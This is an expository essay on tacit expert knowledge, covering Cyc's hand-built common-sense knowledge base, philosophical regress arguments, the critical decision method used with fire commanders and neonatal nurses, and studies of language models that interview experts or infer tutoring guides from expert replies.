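Their first article described coke, the fuel, in three sentences as a hard, grey, porous substance that is left over when people heat coal without air and is useful for extracting metal from ore. To understand this, a reader must know that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people burn fuel to release stored energy. The article also didn't explain why anyone would bother making coke, so the reader has to assume that it is worth more than the coal. Lenat and colleagues were surprised at how much of the unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

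Even the stated facts needed interpretation. The group found six possible meanings for a remark that grebes have small wings, including that the wings are short in absolute terms, short compared with other birds' wings, or small for the size of the bird. The intended meaning was that grebes have smaller wings relative to their body size than other water birds do.

By 2023, Cyc's staff were taking their material from ordinary text. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know at once that the head is the horse's. If "head" becomes "roof", they know the roof is the barn's. A Cyc employee would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads". The employee would add that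 each animal has only one head, keeps it for life, and doesn't share it with another.

Cyc would have needed about 10,000² = 100 million rules to state separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is an oak, and so on for 10,000 kinds of living thing. Its staff instead entered the biological classification and added one general rule, which treats any two groups as having no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

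Nearly all of these rules have exceptions. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) lists "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts", which is false during heart surgery. Cyc's assertions therefore hold only by default and within stated contexts. When assertions conflict, the program compares the arguments for and against a conclusion and generally prefers the more specific ones.

### What the effort produced

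In 1985 Lenat and colleagues estimated that entering the encyclopedia would take their larger staff about 150 person-years. Ten years later, Lenat reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million handwritten assertions using 100,000 basic concepts. By 2023 the figures had grown to 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules and $200 million.

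These figures work out to about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole project. Lenat warned that the number of assertions is a poor measure, since one general rule can replace a million specific ones. Still, he had expected entering knowledge to become much easier once Cyc contained enough to learn from. He planned for it to begin collecting knowledge from text in the mid-1990s, but in 2023 the staff were still checking every assertion by hand.

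The finished system had real uses. In 1995, Lenat described a prototype that looked for errors in databases, such as employees recorded as hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An old organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the knowledge that people who sit together know each other.

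Outside tests were rare. In the Halo pilot, which the company Vulcan launched in 2002, three teams had four months to encode part of a first-year university chemistry syllabus. Their systems then answered 100 new questions, and three chemistry professors graded the answers. Cyc scored slightly lower than the other two on correctness, although it began with far more general knowledge. It also received the lowest marks for its explanations, some of which ran to more than 16 pages. The graders rarely found mistakes in them, but complained that the important chemistry was buried among trivial steps. Like MYCIN, Cyc could list its steps but couldn't choose the ones that a particular reader lacked. MYCIN's explanations left out what a student needed, and Cyc's included much that a chemist could have supplied.

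Liu concludes that there is no evidence that Cyc ever achieved general intelligence, and that the company's secrecy made its record harder to judge. That seems fair. But a disappointing result after 40 years doesn't prove that the task was impossible, though several philosophers have argued that it was.

### Why each rule seems to need another

Lenat and colleagues noticed one version of the problem in 1985. Their method required them to write down the facts a reader needed to understand a sentence, then the facts needed to understand those, and they admitted that this could go on forever.

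Lenat and colleagues traced the background knowledge needed to understand two sentences, "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." The reader has to infer that Wellington heard the news. He would have heard because news about famous people spreads, and it spreads because listeners are curious and people who bring news feel important. The analysis stopped at a short list of basic human goals, and the researchers reported that in practice such chains always ended quickly.

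This is useful evidence, but the analysts stopped when nothing more seemed to need stating, and the curse of knowledge makes that a poor sign that nothing is missing. Lenat's group also asked Cyc questions that anyone who understood the text could answer, and added knowledge whenever it failed. This is a better check, though it reveals only the gaps that somebody thinks to test.

The philosophers' regress concerns how anyone *uses* a rule. Lewis Carroll gave the classic version in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), using an example from geometry. In a tetracycline version, the Tortoise accepts (A) that no child under eight should have tetracycline, and (B) that this patient is six. He refuses to conclude (Z) that this patient shouldn't have it. First, he wants Achilles to write down another premise, (C) that if A and B are true, Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C as well, but then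 asks for (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z is true. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without reaching Z.

A computer avoids the infinite regress in Carroll's story because part of it works without consulting premises. When the conditions of a MYCIN rule matched, the program's code drew the conclusion. The story shows that something other than the rules has to apply them, but not that the list of rules has to be infinite.

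Gilbert Ryle made a related argument in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting the right principle and then following it. People can also consult principles well or badly, since they may pick an irrelevant one. If doing this well always required consulting another principle first, nobody could ever begin.

Cyc's builders met a practical form of this problem, because a program with millions of true assertions still has to find the few that matter. One general method of logical proof could in principle have answered every question, but Lenat noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million consecutive attempts, and his team turned it off. Cyc relied instead on over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. When it was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided so many steps.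 The staff therefore had to elicit knowledge of which facts to use separately from the facts themselves.

John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), used the term "the Background" for abilities that let people understand sentences but are not beliefs or rules. His best-known example compares a request to cut the grass with a request to cut a cake. "Cut" has the same meaning in both, yet someone who ran a lawnmower over the cake would have misunderstood the request. One could add "with a knife", but the listener might then stab the cake. Searle thought people would need the Background to understand every added sentence too.

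To see how this affects written rules, suppose that a hospital wants to state exactly when a physician may break the tetracycline rule:

1. Don't give tetracycline to a child under eight.
2. Ignore rule 1 if the infection threatens the child's life and no other drug will work in time.
3. An infection threatens life if the child is getting worse quickly.
4. A child is getting worse quickly if fever, pulse and alertness have deteriorated more than one would expect.

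Rule 4 now needs a rule about what to expect from this illness in a child of this age, who may have just woken up. The hospital could end the list with a numerical threshold, but the threshold would be wrong for some children, and someone would have to notice which ones. Clancey observed a similar drawback in NEOMYCIN. Replacing a rule of thumb with the exact conditions for using it made the program check more information, and it might then fail to apply the rule where it would have helped.

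MYCIN avoided the problem by prompting its user for judgements that take medical training, such as whether J. Smith is a compromised host. Its results confirm that a system of rules can work. This is consistent with the regress arguments, which show that something other than the rules has to apply them. A simple interpreter can do that only if a person has already made the difficult judgements, and Cyc was supposed to work without that person.

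### The reply that knowing how is knowing that

Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagreed in *Knowing How* (2001). On their account, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that *this* is a way for her to ride.

Stanley and Williamson argue that Ryle's regress needs two premises that are never true together. The first is that whenever people do something, they use knowledge of how to do it. This holds only for intentional actions, since people digest food without knowing how to. The second is that people can use a piece of knowledge only by first considering it. For the regress to continue, this considering would also have to be an intentional action, and usually no such action takes place. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Carl Ginet, a person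 turns a doorknob and pushes, using the knowledge that this opens the door, without first thinking about it.

This is a good answer to Ryle, but it gives little help to someone trying to write the knowledge down. Suppose Hannah can't ride a bicycle, and she watches John cycle past. She may know that what he is doing is a way for her to ride, and still fall off when she tries it. Stanley and Williamson respond that to know how to ride, she must also think of this way of riding under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly in the form in which she could act on it. Even if they are right that John and Hannah know the same fact, Hannah lacks that practical way of thinking, and writing the fact down doesn't supply it.

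The reply also depends on a person who can act on knowledge without consulting it. Writing down a rule doesn't supply such a person, so the designers of MYCIN and Cyc still had to provide something that could use their rules.

### Dreyfus, Polanyi and language models

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the whole approach in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought researchers had assumed without evidence that people's everyday background knowledge consists of separate facts. A chair, for example, makes sense only to someone familiar with tired legs, bodies that bend at the knee, tables, and the occasions on which people sit. Dreyfus held that people mostly cope with these things through skill and don't store them as a list.

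Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that an expert who has to state rules falls back on the ones beginners use. MYCIN nevertheless showed that stated rules can match experts on a narrow task. Hubert Dreyfus's prediction that attempts to list common-sense knowledge would not succeed has held up much better.

Language models learned much of this background by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, without anyone listing it. Lenat had argued in 1995 that word statistics could not settle who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence." In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, reported that by 2019 language models had scored above 90% on a test made of such sentences. Current models routinely interpret these sentences correctly.

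Lenat and Marcus also argued that much common sense is missing from text because it is too obvious to write, such as the fact that people believe cats can breathe. Hardly anyone states this, but writers constantly rely on it, and it affects what they do write. A story in which a girl checks whether her cat is still breathing makes sense only if she believes that cats breathe, so a system that learns to predict such stories can pick up the belief. Cyc's staff used the same kind of clue when they studied the wet horse, but they had to find each one themselves.

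This supports Dreyfus's claim that a machine wouldn't get common sense from a list of facts. But it counts against the argument he and his brother made in 1988 that a neural network would learn to generalise as people do only if it had human needs and a humanlike body. Language models have neither, yet they cope with a wide range of everyday situations in conversation. Even if they borrowed the results of having a body from the people who wrote the text, that would still mean a learner can get this background second-hand.

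Robots, however, still seem to need practice or demonstrations to learn physical skills. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described a model that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never encountered. Its training data included text and images from the web, but also about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework and recordings of other robots. The 2026 trial of novices in a biology laboratory is weaker evidence for the same point, since participants found videos more helpful than any language model.

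Polanyi was also partly right that a skill nobody can fully specify has to pass from person to person by example. Language models learned from examples rather than stated rules, but the examples were written, and no master had to be present.

His remark that we know more than we can tell applies well to language models themselves. Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, another determined that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation was wrong. Asking the model was not enough to learn its real procedure, but the researchers could put part of it into words by examining the network directly.

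## Interviewing nurses and fire commanders about their own decisions

People, like language models, can give a convincing account of a procedure they did not use. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

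Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment that is closer to expert problem solving. In 1931, Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The solution is to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within a minute. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had imagined monkeys swinging from trees.

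Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour often rely on general beliefs about what causes that kind of behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who asks an expert, "How do you do it?" The expert may sincerely answer with what the textbooks recommend, which the interviewer could have learned without the interview.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that some verbal reports are much better than others, and researchers can predict which. People can report a thought while they are attending to it. They do worse with thoughts they had some time ago, and worse still with influences they never attended to, such as the position of the stockings. Ericsson and Simon therefore recommended that people think aloud during a task without explaining themselves. In 2011, Ericsson and two colleagues pooled 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had almost no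 effect on performance, but explaining one's thoughts improved it, which suggests that explaining changes the thinking the researcher wants to observe.

Experts who think aloud, however, can leave out many of their own steps because they no longer attend to them. The method is also impractical in an emergency, since researchers cannot schedule a dangerous fire and few commanders would agree to describe their thoughts while fighting one.

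### A burning tanker, stage by stage

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method for such cases in the 1980s. It is a form of cognitive task analysis, a group of methods that try to identify the knowledge and judgements behind skilled work. Interviewers ask about one particular event rather than the expert's methods in general. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) recommends choosing an unusual event that the expert could handle because of experience. Experts deal with routine events too automatically to say much about them, and they would be novices at a completely new problem.

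The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident, preferably a recent one in which someone with less experience might have failed. One fire chief chose an incident from 18 months earlier, when a tanker full of jet fuel had overturned and caught fire on a motorway ramp. He had never dealt with a tanker fire before, and a second tanker stood about 15 metres from the first.

The expert then tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. This lets the expert decide what was important. The researchers also found that people cooperated better when the interviewer listened instead of interrogating them.

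Next, the interviewer and the expert go back over the story and build a timeline of what happened and what the expert knew at each moment. The dispatcher had given the chief the wrong location, so he drove towards a column of black smoke and arrived within two minutes of the call. About 30 seconds later, he learned from the injured driver what the tanker was carrying. Going through the events again exposes gaps and contradictions and may bring back details that the first telling left out.

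The interviewer uses the timeline to find decision points, where the expert could have acted differently, and moments when his understanding of the situation changed. One such moment for the chief came when a storm sewer behind him burst into flame. He realised that burning fuel had got into the sewers and that he could no longer manage everything himself. He called for more crews and put the next chief to arrive in charge of the sewers.

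At each of these points, the interviewer asks what the expert saw or heard, what he was trying to achieve, what else he could have done and how he chose. These probes partly make up for mismatched salience, since an interviewer who doesn't know which details matter can still ask what the expert noticed. The chief recalled being relieved on arriving that the tank had split lengthwise, which made an explosion less likely than if it had broken in half. He probably wouldn't have mentioned this if asked how he assesses fires.

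Finally, the interviewer asks what a less experienced officer might have got wrong. In a fire at a chemical plant, nearby storage tanks were at risk of exploding. Firefighters usually use foam on burning chemicals, so a novice might have applied it immediately, or used it together with water, which would have diluted the foam. The commander cooled the tanks with water first, and judged from the steam and heat waves coming off them when he could safely switch to foam.

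Asking experts about novices gives them a reason to mention things that seem too obvious to say. But they have to imagine the novice, and the experts Hinds studied were poor at predicting how well novices would perform. Interviewers may get better answers by describing mistakes that real beginners have made.

### What the fire commanders reported

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) used an early version of the method with 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. The officers described 32 incidents, in which the researchers identified 156 decision points. The officers had made 132 of these decisions in under a minute.

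The researchers expected to hear about difficult choices, but the officers rarely thought they had made any. They said they had simply seen what to do. To confirm that a decision point existed, the interviewers had to ask what else someone might have done, and sometimes suggest an alternative that only a foolish novice would choose.

| How the officer decided | Ordinary incidents | Pumping-station fire |
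|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar type of situation | 114 | 10 |
| Remembered one particular earlier incident | 3 | 0 |
| Compared two or more options | 10 | 8 |
| Worked out a new option | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 134 | 22 |

Klein and colleagues called this pattern recognition-primed decision making. An experienced commander recognises a situation as typical and thinks of a typical response. If there is time, he imagines carrying it out and looks for problems. One rescuer had to lift an unconscious woman from an overpass. He considered the usual harness and rejected it, then considered a strap and rejected that too. He then pictured a ladder belt working and used it, without ever comparing the three options with one another.

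The exception in the table supports this interpretation. The fire at an oil pumping station took about a week to contain, and the local officers had no experience of anything like it. They compared options or worked out new ones at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in the other incidents. But they had more time and usually decided in groups, either of which could also have made them deliberate more.

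The interviewers took some care not to bias the answers toward the result they wanted. They asked first about rules and deliberate comparisons, and turned to other descriptions only if the officer could not report either. But they did not formally measure whether independent coders would classify the decisions the same way. Eleven of the incidents were also more than three years old, so some officers may have forgotten options they had briefly considered.

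One incident shows how much the method can add to an expert's own explanation. A lieutenant led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and strangely quiet. He suddenly ordered everyone out. Less than a minute later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense".

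Klein and colleagues suggested instead that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not fit together as they would in an ordinary house fire. This was their own explanation, based on details the lieutenant supplied. It is plausible, because a floor between the crew and the fire would muffle the noise and keep the water off the flames. It is also more useful to trainees than advice to have a sixth sense, because they can learn to notice a hot, quiet room.

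### Nurses who recognised infection early

Premature babies can die quickly from sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. In the early 1990s, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who sometimes recognised sepsis before a blood test came back positive. Many of the nurses called this intuition and could not say how they did it.

In one of the incidents, two nurses judged the same baby differently. A nurse who was still learning the work had noticed that the baby was sleepy, that her temperature had fallen slightly and that a prick on her heel was still bleeding. The nurse had an ordinary explanation for each sign, and turned up the heat in the incubator. An experienced nurse walked past, thought the baby looked wrong and called a doctor, who started antibiotics immediately. A blood test later confirmed sepsis. The less experienced nurse had seen the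 signs herself but needed someone to tell her what they meant together.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed 17 nurses, who averaged 13 years in nursing and eight in neonatal intensive care. The nurses' accounts contained 70 cues to a baby's condition, 25 of which did not appear in the medical research or training literature of the time. Some cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and a colleague later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to build a training programme.

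This is a strong result for the method, since more than a third of the cues were new to the literature. But a cue can be missing from textbooks because it is useless. The nurses had mostly described occasions when their judgement helped a baby, and such stories can't reveal how often the same signs appeared in babies who were well. Suppose 5% of babies have an infection, and a sign appears in 80% of those babies and 20% of the others. The chance that a baby with the sign is infected is then

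(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 17%.

A nurse who remembered only the infected babies would think the sign much more reliable than that.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) interviewed 19 nurses about necrotising enterocolitis, a disease that kills part of a baby's bowel. Each nurse described a case she had suspected correctly, then any false alarm and any case she had missed. Militello divided the stories into 117 stages, starting a new stage each time a nurse's assessment changed, and recorded the cues and level of concern at each.

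Nursing texts already listed the common signs of the disease, but usually without separating early signs from late ones. The early signs are hard to interpret because nearly every baby in intensive care shows some of them at some point. For instance, the nurses mentioned a swelling belly in 29% of stages at the lowest level of concern and 45% at the next. Militello found that they relied on combinations of signs:

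- One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or undigested milk in the stomach, made a nurse watch for more.
- Two or more of these, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or more frequent pauses in breathing, usually made her call a doctor or the nurse in charge.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, made her call a doctor immediately.

These rules would fit on a card, so much of this knowledge was tacit only because nobody had written it down, although recognising that a baby's colour has changed still takes practice.

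Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five with less experience. She suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn these strategies. It is also possible that the experienced nurses knew more but the interviews didn't capture it. Her published figures combine correct suspicions with false alarms, so they don't show which cues distinguished sick babies from healthy ones.

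Researchers have continued to use the critical decision method to study both fires and sepsis. *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues* identified 41 cues from interviews with 30 firefighters in the UK and Nigeria. For *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training for Early Recognition* (2016), Patterson, Militello and colleagues held 14 interviews about sepsis to find out how experts and novices differ in what they notice. They then built simulations that reproduced the cues, so that trainees can practise recognising them rather than only read about them.

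### What other methods can reach

The critical decision method is good at finding cues and changes in someone's understanding, but it is slow for collecting ordinary facts.

| Method | What the expert does | What it reaches best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol analysis | Thinks aloud while solving a problem | The order of conscious steps | Misses steps the expert no longer notices |
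| Repertory grid | Says how two of three cases are alike and the third differs, then rates every case on that quality | Distinctions between cases | Forces each distinction into a pair of opposites |
| Card sort | Groups cards that name concepts or cases | Categories | Reveals little about how the expert uses them |
| Concept map | Joins concepts with labelled arrows | Facts and how they relate | Weak on timing and on what things look like |
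| Critical decision method | Goes back over one difficult incident | Cues, expectations and changes of plan | Depends on memory |

The repertory grid is useful because experts can often compare cases more easily than they can define their concepts. But the method requires opposites, and Klein and MacGregor warn that these may not be the ones the expert uses. The logical opposite of "ambiguous" is "unambiguous", but for a particular person it might be "things I understand". The number of possible comparisons also grows quickly. Ten cases can form 120 groups of three and 20 can form 1,140, so the interviewer has to choose which groups to ask about.

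Robert Hoffman, who studied experts in aerial photography and weather forecasting, proposed comparing elicitation methods by how many informative statements they produce per minute, including preparation and analysis time. Structured interviews and special tasks did better on this measure than open-ended conversation. In his later work with forecasters, concept mapping was an efficient way to collect facts about the weather, while the critical decision method took longer but showed more clearly how forecasters reasoned. Mike Burton, Nigel Shadbolt and colleagues also compared methods and found that card sorts did well, while thinking aloud produced relatively little for the time it took.

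This measure is useful for planning a project, but it counts all informative statements equally. For example, "jet fuel burns" and "a lengthwise split makes an explosion less likely" would each count as one, although every firefighter knows the first. It also doesn't count what the expert left out.

### How much experts leave out

Surgery provides some of the best estimates of how much experts leave out, because researchers can break an operation into steps. Maura Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three experts teaching an emergency cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens a patient's airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed these experts and three other surgeons, and combined the results into a list of 46 steps.

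When teaching, the experts left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained *how* to perform an action only 13% of the time. In the later interviews, they described 44% of the steps without help and 66% when the interviewer prompted them. In an earlier study, Richard Clark and colleagues found that trauma surgeons left out nearly 70% of another emergency procedure when they described it unaided.

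These percentages depend on the list, which combines what several surgeons said and so may contain steps that one of them considers unnecessary or performs differently. A teacher may also reasonably skip what students already know, but a surgeon can hardly expect them to know the decisions in an operation they are just learning. Prompting helped a lot, but surgeons still left out a third of the steps on average, which is a good reason to interview several experts.

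The extra detail seems to improve training. Christine Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon (2013) combined studies that compared training based on cognitive task analysis with other training, and found that people trained the first way scored 0.87 standard deviations higher on average. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person in that group would score higher than about 81% of people who received other training.

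That is a large effect for an educational method, but the studies were few and their results varied with the method and setting. Designers who spend weeks interviewing experts may also put more effort into the rest of the course. A stricter comparison would give two groups courses prepared with equal care, one based on these interviews and the other on what experts say unaided.

### Could the experts be inventing their cues?

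Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest that a nurse might say she noticed a baby's colour because colour is a plausible thing to notice. Asking about a particular moment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Repeated questioning may increase it, since the interviewer clearly expects an answer.

The claim that a cue indicates what the expert thinks it does needs checking, and so does the claim that she used it. A course designer mainly needs the first to be true, because trainees will benefit from learning a sign that predicts infection even if the nurse has misremembered why she was worried.

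Some common checks test neither claim directly. Militello had two people independently code 24 of her 117 stages, and they agreed well about which cues the nurses mentioned (kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the coders read the transcripts in the same way, but they could agree just as well about a cue that a nurse had invented.

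Asking other experts is somewhat better. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method to derive nursing student training requirements*, by Saravanan, Jones and colleagues, combines the interviews with a Delphi study, a procedure for reaching agreement among experts. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) similarly asked five senior software engineers to break down tasks that needed tacit knowledge, and then to rate an edited list of one another's examples. Consulting several experts can remove one person's odd habits, but not a mistake that the whole profession shares, like the old belief that bacteria in the spinal fluid "eat glucose".

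Researchers can use records to test whether a cue predicts the outcome, provided the records include patients who turned out to be well. Such evidence supports one sign of infection on Militello's list, more frequent slowing of the heartbeat. Researchers found that unusual heart-rate patterns often appear before doctors diagnose sepsis in premature babies. In a trial of about 3,000 very small babies, reported by Joseph Moorman and colleagues in 2011, 8.1% died when staff could see a score based on these patterns, compared with 10.2% when they could not.

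To test whether an expert *uses* a cue, researchers can vary it and watch her judgements. They might give a nurse 60 descriptions of babies, ask how worried she would be about each, and fit an equation such as

worry = a + b₁ × swelling + b₂ × colour change + b₃ × pauses in breathing.

If b₂ is close to zero, colour had little effect on her answers, whatever she said in the interview. Klein and MacGregor point out that such an equation can predict a person's judgements without matching how they think. It would also be unfair to the nurse if a written description of a baby's colour left out what she looks for.

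Some experts may also have nothing reliable to report. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a chance to learn its patterns. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Neonatal nurses meet both conditions fairly well, because they watch many babies for hours at a time and usually learn within days whether an infection developed. People who predict political events years ahead meet them much less well. An interviewer could elicit detailed cues from either group, so it is worth checking an expert's track record before starting.

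### Language models as interviewers

These interviews are time-consuming. A session with a fire commander took about two hours, and coding each incident took another three to seven. A language model could conduct far more interviews, and its training would already cover most of the textbook material, which might help it identify answers that go beyond the textbook. Researchers have also used cognitive task analysis with mathematics teachers to improve how language models tutor.

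Cervera (2026), in *Expert Mind*, proposes a system for preserving the knowledge of engineers about to retire from the energy industry. It would record structured interviews and think-aloud sessions, use a language model to extract facts, rules of thumb and warning signs, and let other employees ask questions about them. Its targets include accuracy above 85% and a 20% reduction in the time new staff need to become productive, but there are no results yet.

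In Cervera's design, the engineer must approve each item before it enters the database. This should catch many of the model's errors but won't catch many omissions, because an expert who fills in the missing steps without noticing will think the record is complete. The planned comparison between new staff with and without the system would be a better test.

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, randomly assigning many of them to an AI or a human interviewer. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. So a model can run a structured interview that gives recruiters useful information. But recruiters already know roughly what to ask an applicant, whereas someone interviewing a nurse about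 sepsis may have to discover which questions matter.

A model might also ask leading questions. If it asks whether the baby's skin looked mottled, a nurse who doesn't quite remember may agree, and the textbook's cue will appear in the record as hers. Researchers could test this by having a model and a trained person interview different surgeons about the same operation. They could count the missing steps, check for steps that came from the interviewer, and see which set of instructions helps trainees more.

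## Inferring what mathematics tutors know from what they do

Even a good interviewer learns only what the expert can put into words. But experts also show what they know in their work, and someone who studies enough examples might find patterns the experts would never think to mention. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this by having a language model read expert mathematics teachers' replies to pupils' mistakes and write a guide to answering such mistakes. They compared it with a guide that other researchers had based on interviews with teachers.

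Both the replies and the interview guide came from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which used 700 excerpts from a text-based tutoring service for primary-school pupils. Each excerpt ends with a pupil's mistake. In one, a pupil works out how many cookies Mike has left after eating three of his four, and answers ten. The novice tutor called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. An experienced teacher, shown the same mistake, suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

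To find out how experienced teachers choose their replies, Wang and colleagues used cognitive task analysis with four of them. Two of the teachers revised tutors' replies and discussed them with a researcher every week, explaining what they had noticed, how they wanted to react and why. The other two checked the resulting guide, which has three steps:

1. Decide what kind of error the pupil made, such as a guess or a careless slip.
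2. Choose a strategy. The guide lists ten, including asking a question, giving a hint and simplifying the problem.
3. Identify the intention behind the strategy. The guide lists ten of these too, including motivating the pupil and diagnosing the mistake.

This guide improved GPT-4's replies in its first test. Teachers compared new replies with the original tutors' replies, without knowing where any of them came from, on a scale from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better). The experts' replies averaged 1.02. Replies from OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 0.51 without the guide and 0.84 when the model first chose an error, a strategy and an intention for each case. When the researchers made those choices at random, the average was only 0.26, so the choices had to suit the mistake.

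### The guide that a model wrote

Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to a later model, GPT-4o. Each came with labelled replies from the novice tutor and an expert. They asked the model to work out the decisions that experts make before they reply. The result was an eight-step guide.

| Step in the model's guide | Closest item in the interview guide |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the mistake | Step 1, the kind of error |
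| 2. Acknowledge the pupil's effort | "Encourage the student", one of ten strategies |
| 3. Clarify the concept | "Explain a concept", one of ten strategies |
| 4. Ask probing questions | "Ask a question", one of ten strategies |
| 5. Give an example that shows the correct method | "Provide a worked example", one of ten strategies |
| 6. Encourage another attempt | None |
| 7. Check that the pupil understands | "Get the student to elaborate their answer", one of ten intentions |
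| 8. End with praise and encouragement | "Motivate the student", one of ten intentions |

Only the sixth step is completely new. The larger change is that optional teaching actions became steps to follow every time, in a fixed order. The interview guide lists ten strategies and ten intentions without explaining when to use each, so a novice has to judge that alone. Following the model's guide takes much less judgement.

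The guide is less convincing as a description of how experts think, and reads more like a plan for a short lesson. The prompt specified decisions that come before the first reply, but the last step is about how to end the conversation, and a tutor can check whether the pupil has understood only after explaining something.

### Testing the guides on a model and on novices

In the first test, GPT-4o replied to 122 mistakes that it had not seen while writing the guide. It then scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded, and Cho and colleagues averaged the three scores. They also tested two other guides that GPT-4o wrote, one without seeing any conversations and one from the conversations but limited to three steps, to match the interview guide.

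The second test used people. Cho and colleagues recruited 500 adults who had never tutored mathematics and kept 456 for the analysis. Everyone saw three example conversations with expert replies, and all but one group also read a guide. They then answered five mistakes each. GPT-4o scored their replies for usefulness and caring, and the researchers calculated

gap = expert's score − novice's score

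for the same mistake, so a negative gap means that the novices scored higher.

| Guide | Model's replies: points gained over no guide | Novices' gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Interview guide | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o, no conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| GPT-4o, conversations, free format | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The free-format guide outperformed the interview guide by 0.246 points in the first test and reduced the novices' gap by a further 0.517 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. But the plausible range for the gap of −0.088 is −0.784 to 0.607, so the novices may still have been well behind the experts.

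The effect on novices is also small compared with how much their replies varied. In a simpler analysis, the choice of guide explained about 1% of the variation in the gap. GPT-4o wrote ten versions of each guide, but the novices saw only one, which the researchers picked as representative, so part of the advantage could come from the wording of that version.

### Why replies can contain what interviews miss

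The interviewers asked the teachers about their decisions. A teacher who encourages every pupil doesn't have to decide whether to, so the habit may never come up in an interview, but it will appear in hundreds of replies to pupils. In the same way, a visitor to a laboratory can copy a useful habit that the people there have never noticed.

The teachers had another reason not to mention encouragement in the interviews. The researchers had already asked them to make the tutors' replies "more useful and caring", so caring was common ground and nobody needed to list it as a step. When Wang and colleagues tested the guide on GPT-4, they also told the model to be useful and caring, but Cho and colleagues did not include this in their prompt for GPT-4o. They may have removed some of the background knowledge that the guide relied on, and then found that the guide produced less caring replies.

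Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's claim that we know more than we can tell, but the results support at most a weak version of it. At least part of what the interviews missed is easy to put into words. Any of the four teachers could have said "Acknowledge the pupil's effort" if asked, though perhaps they hadn't noticed that they did this.

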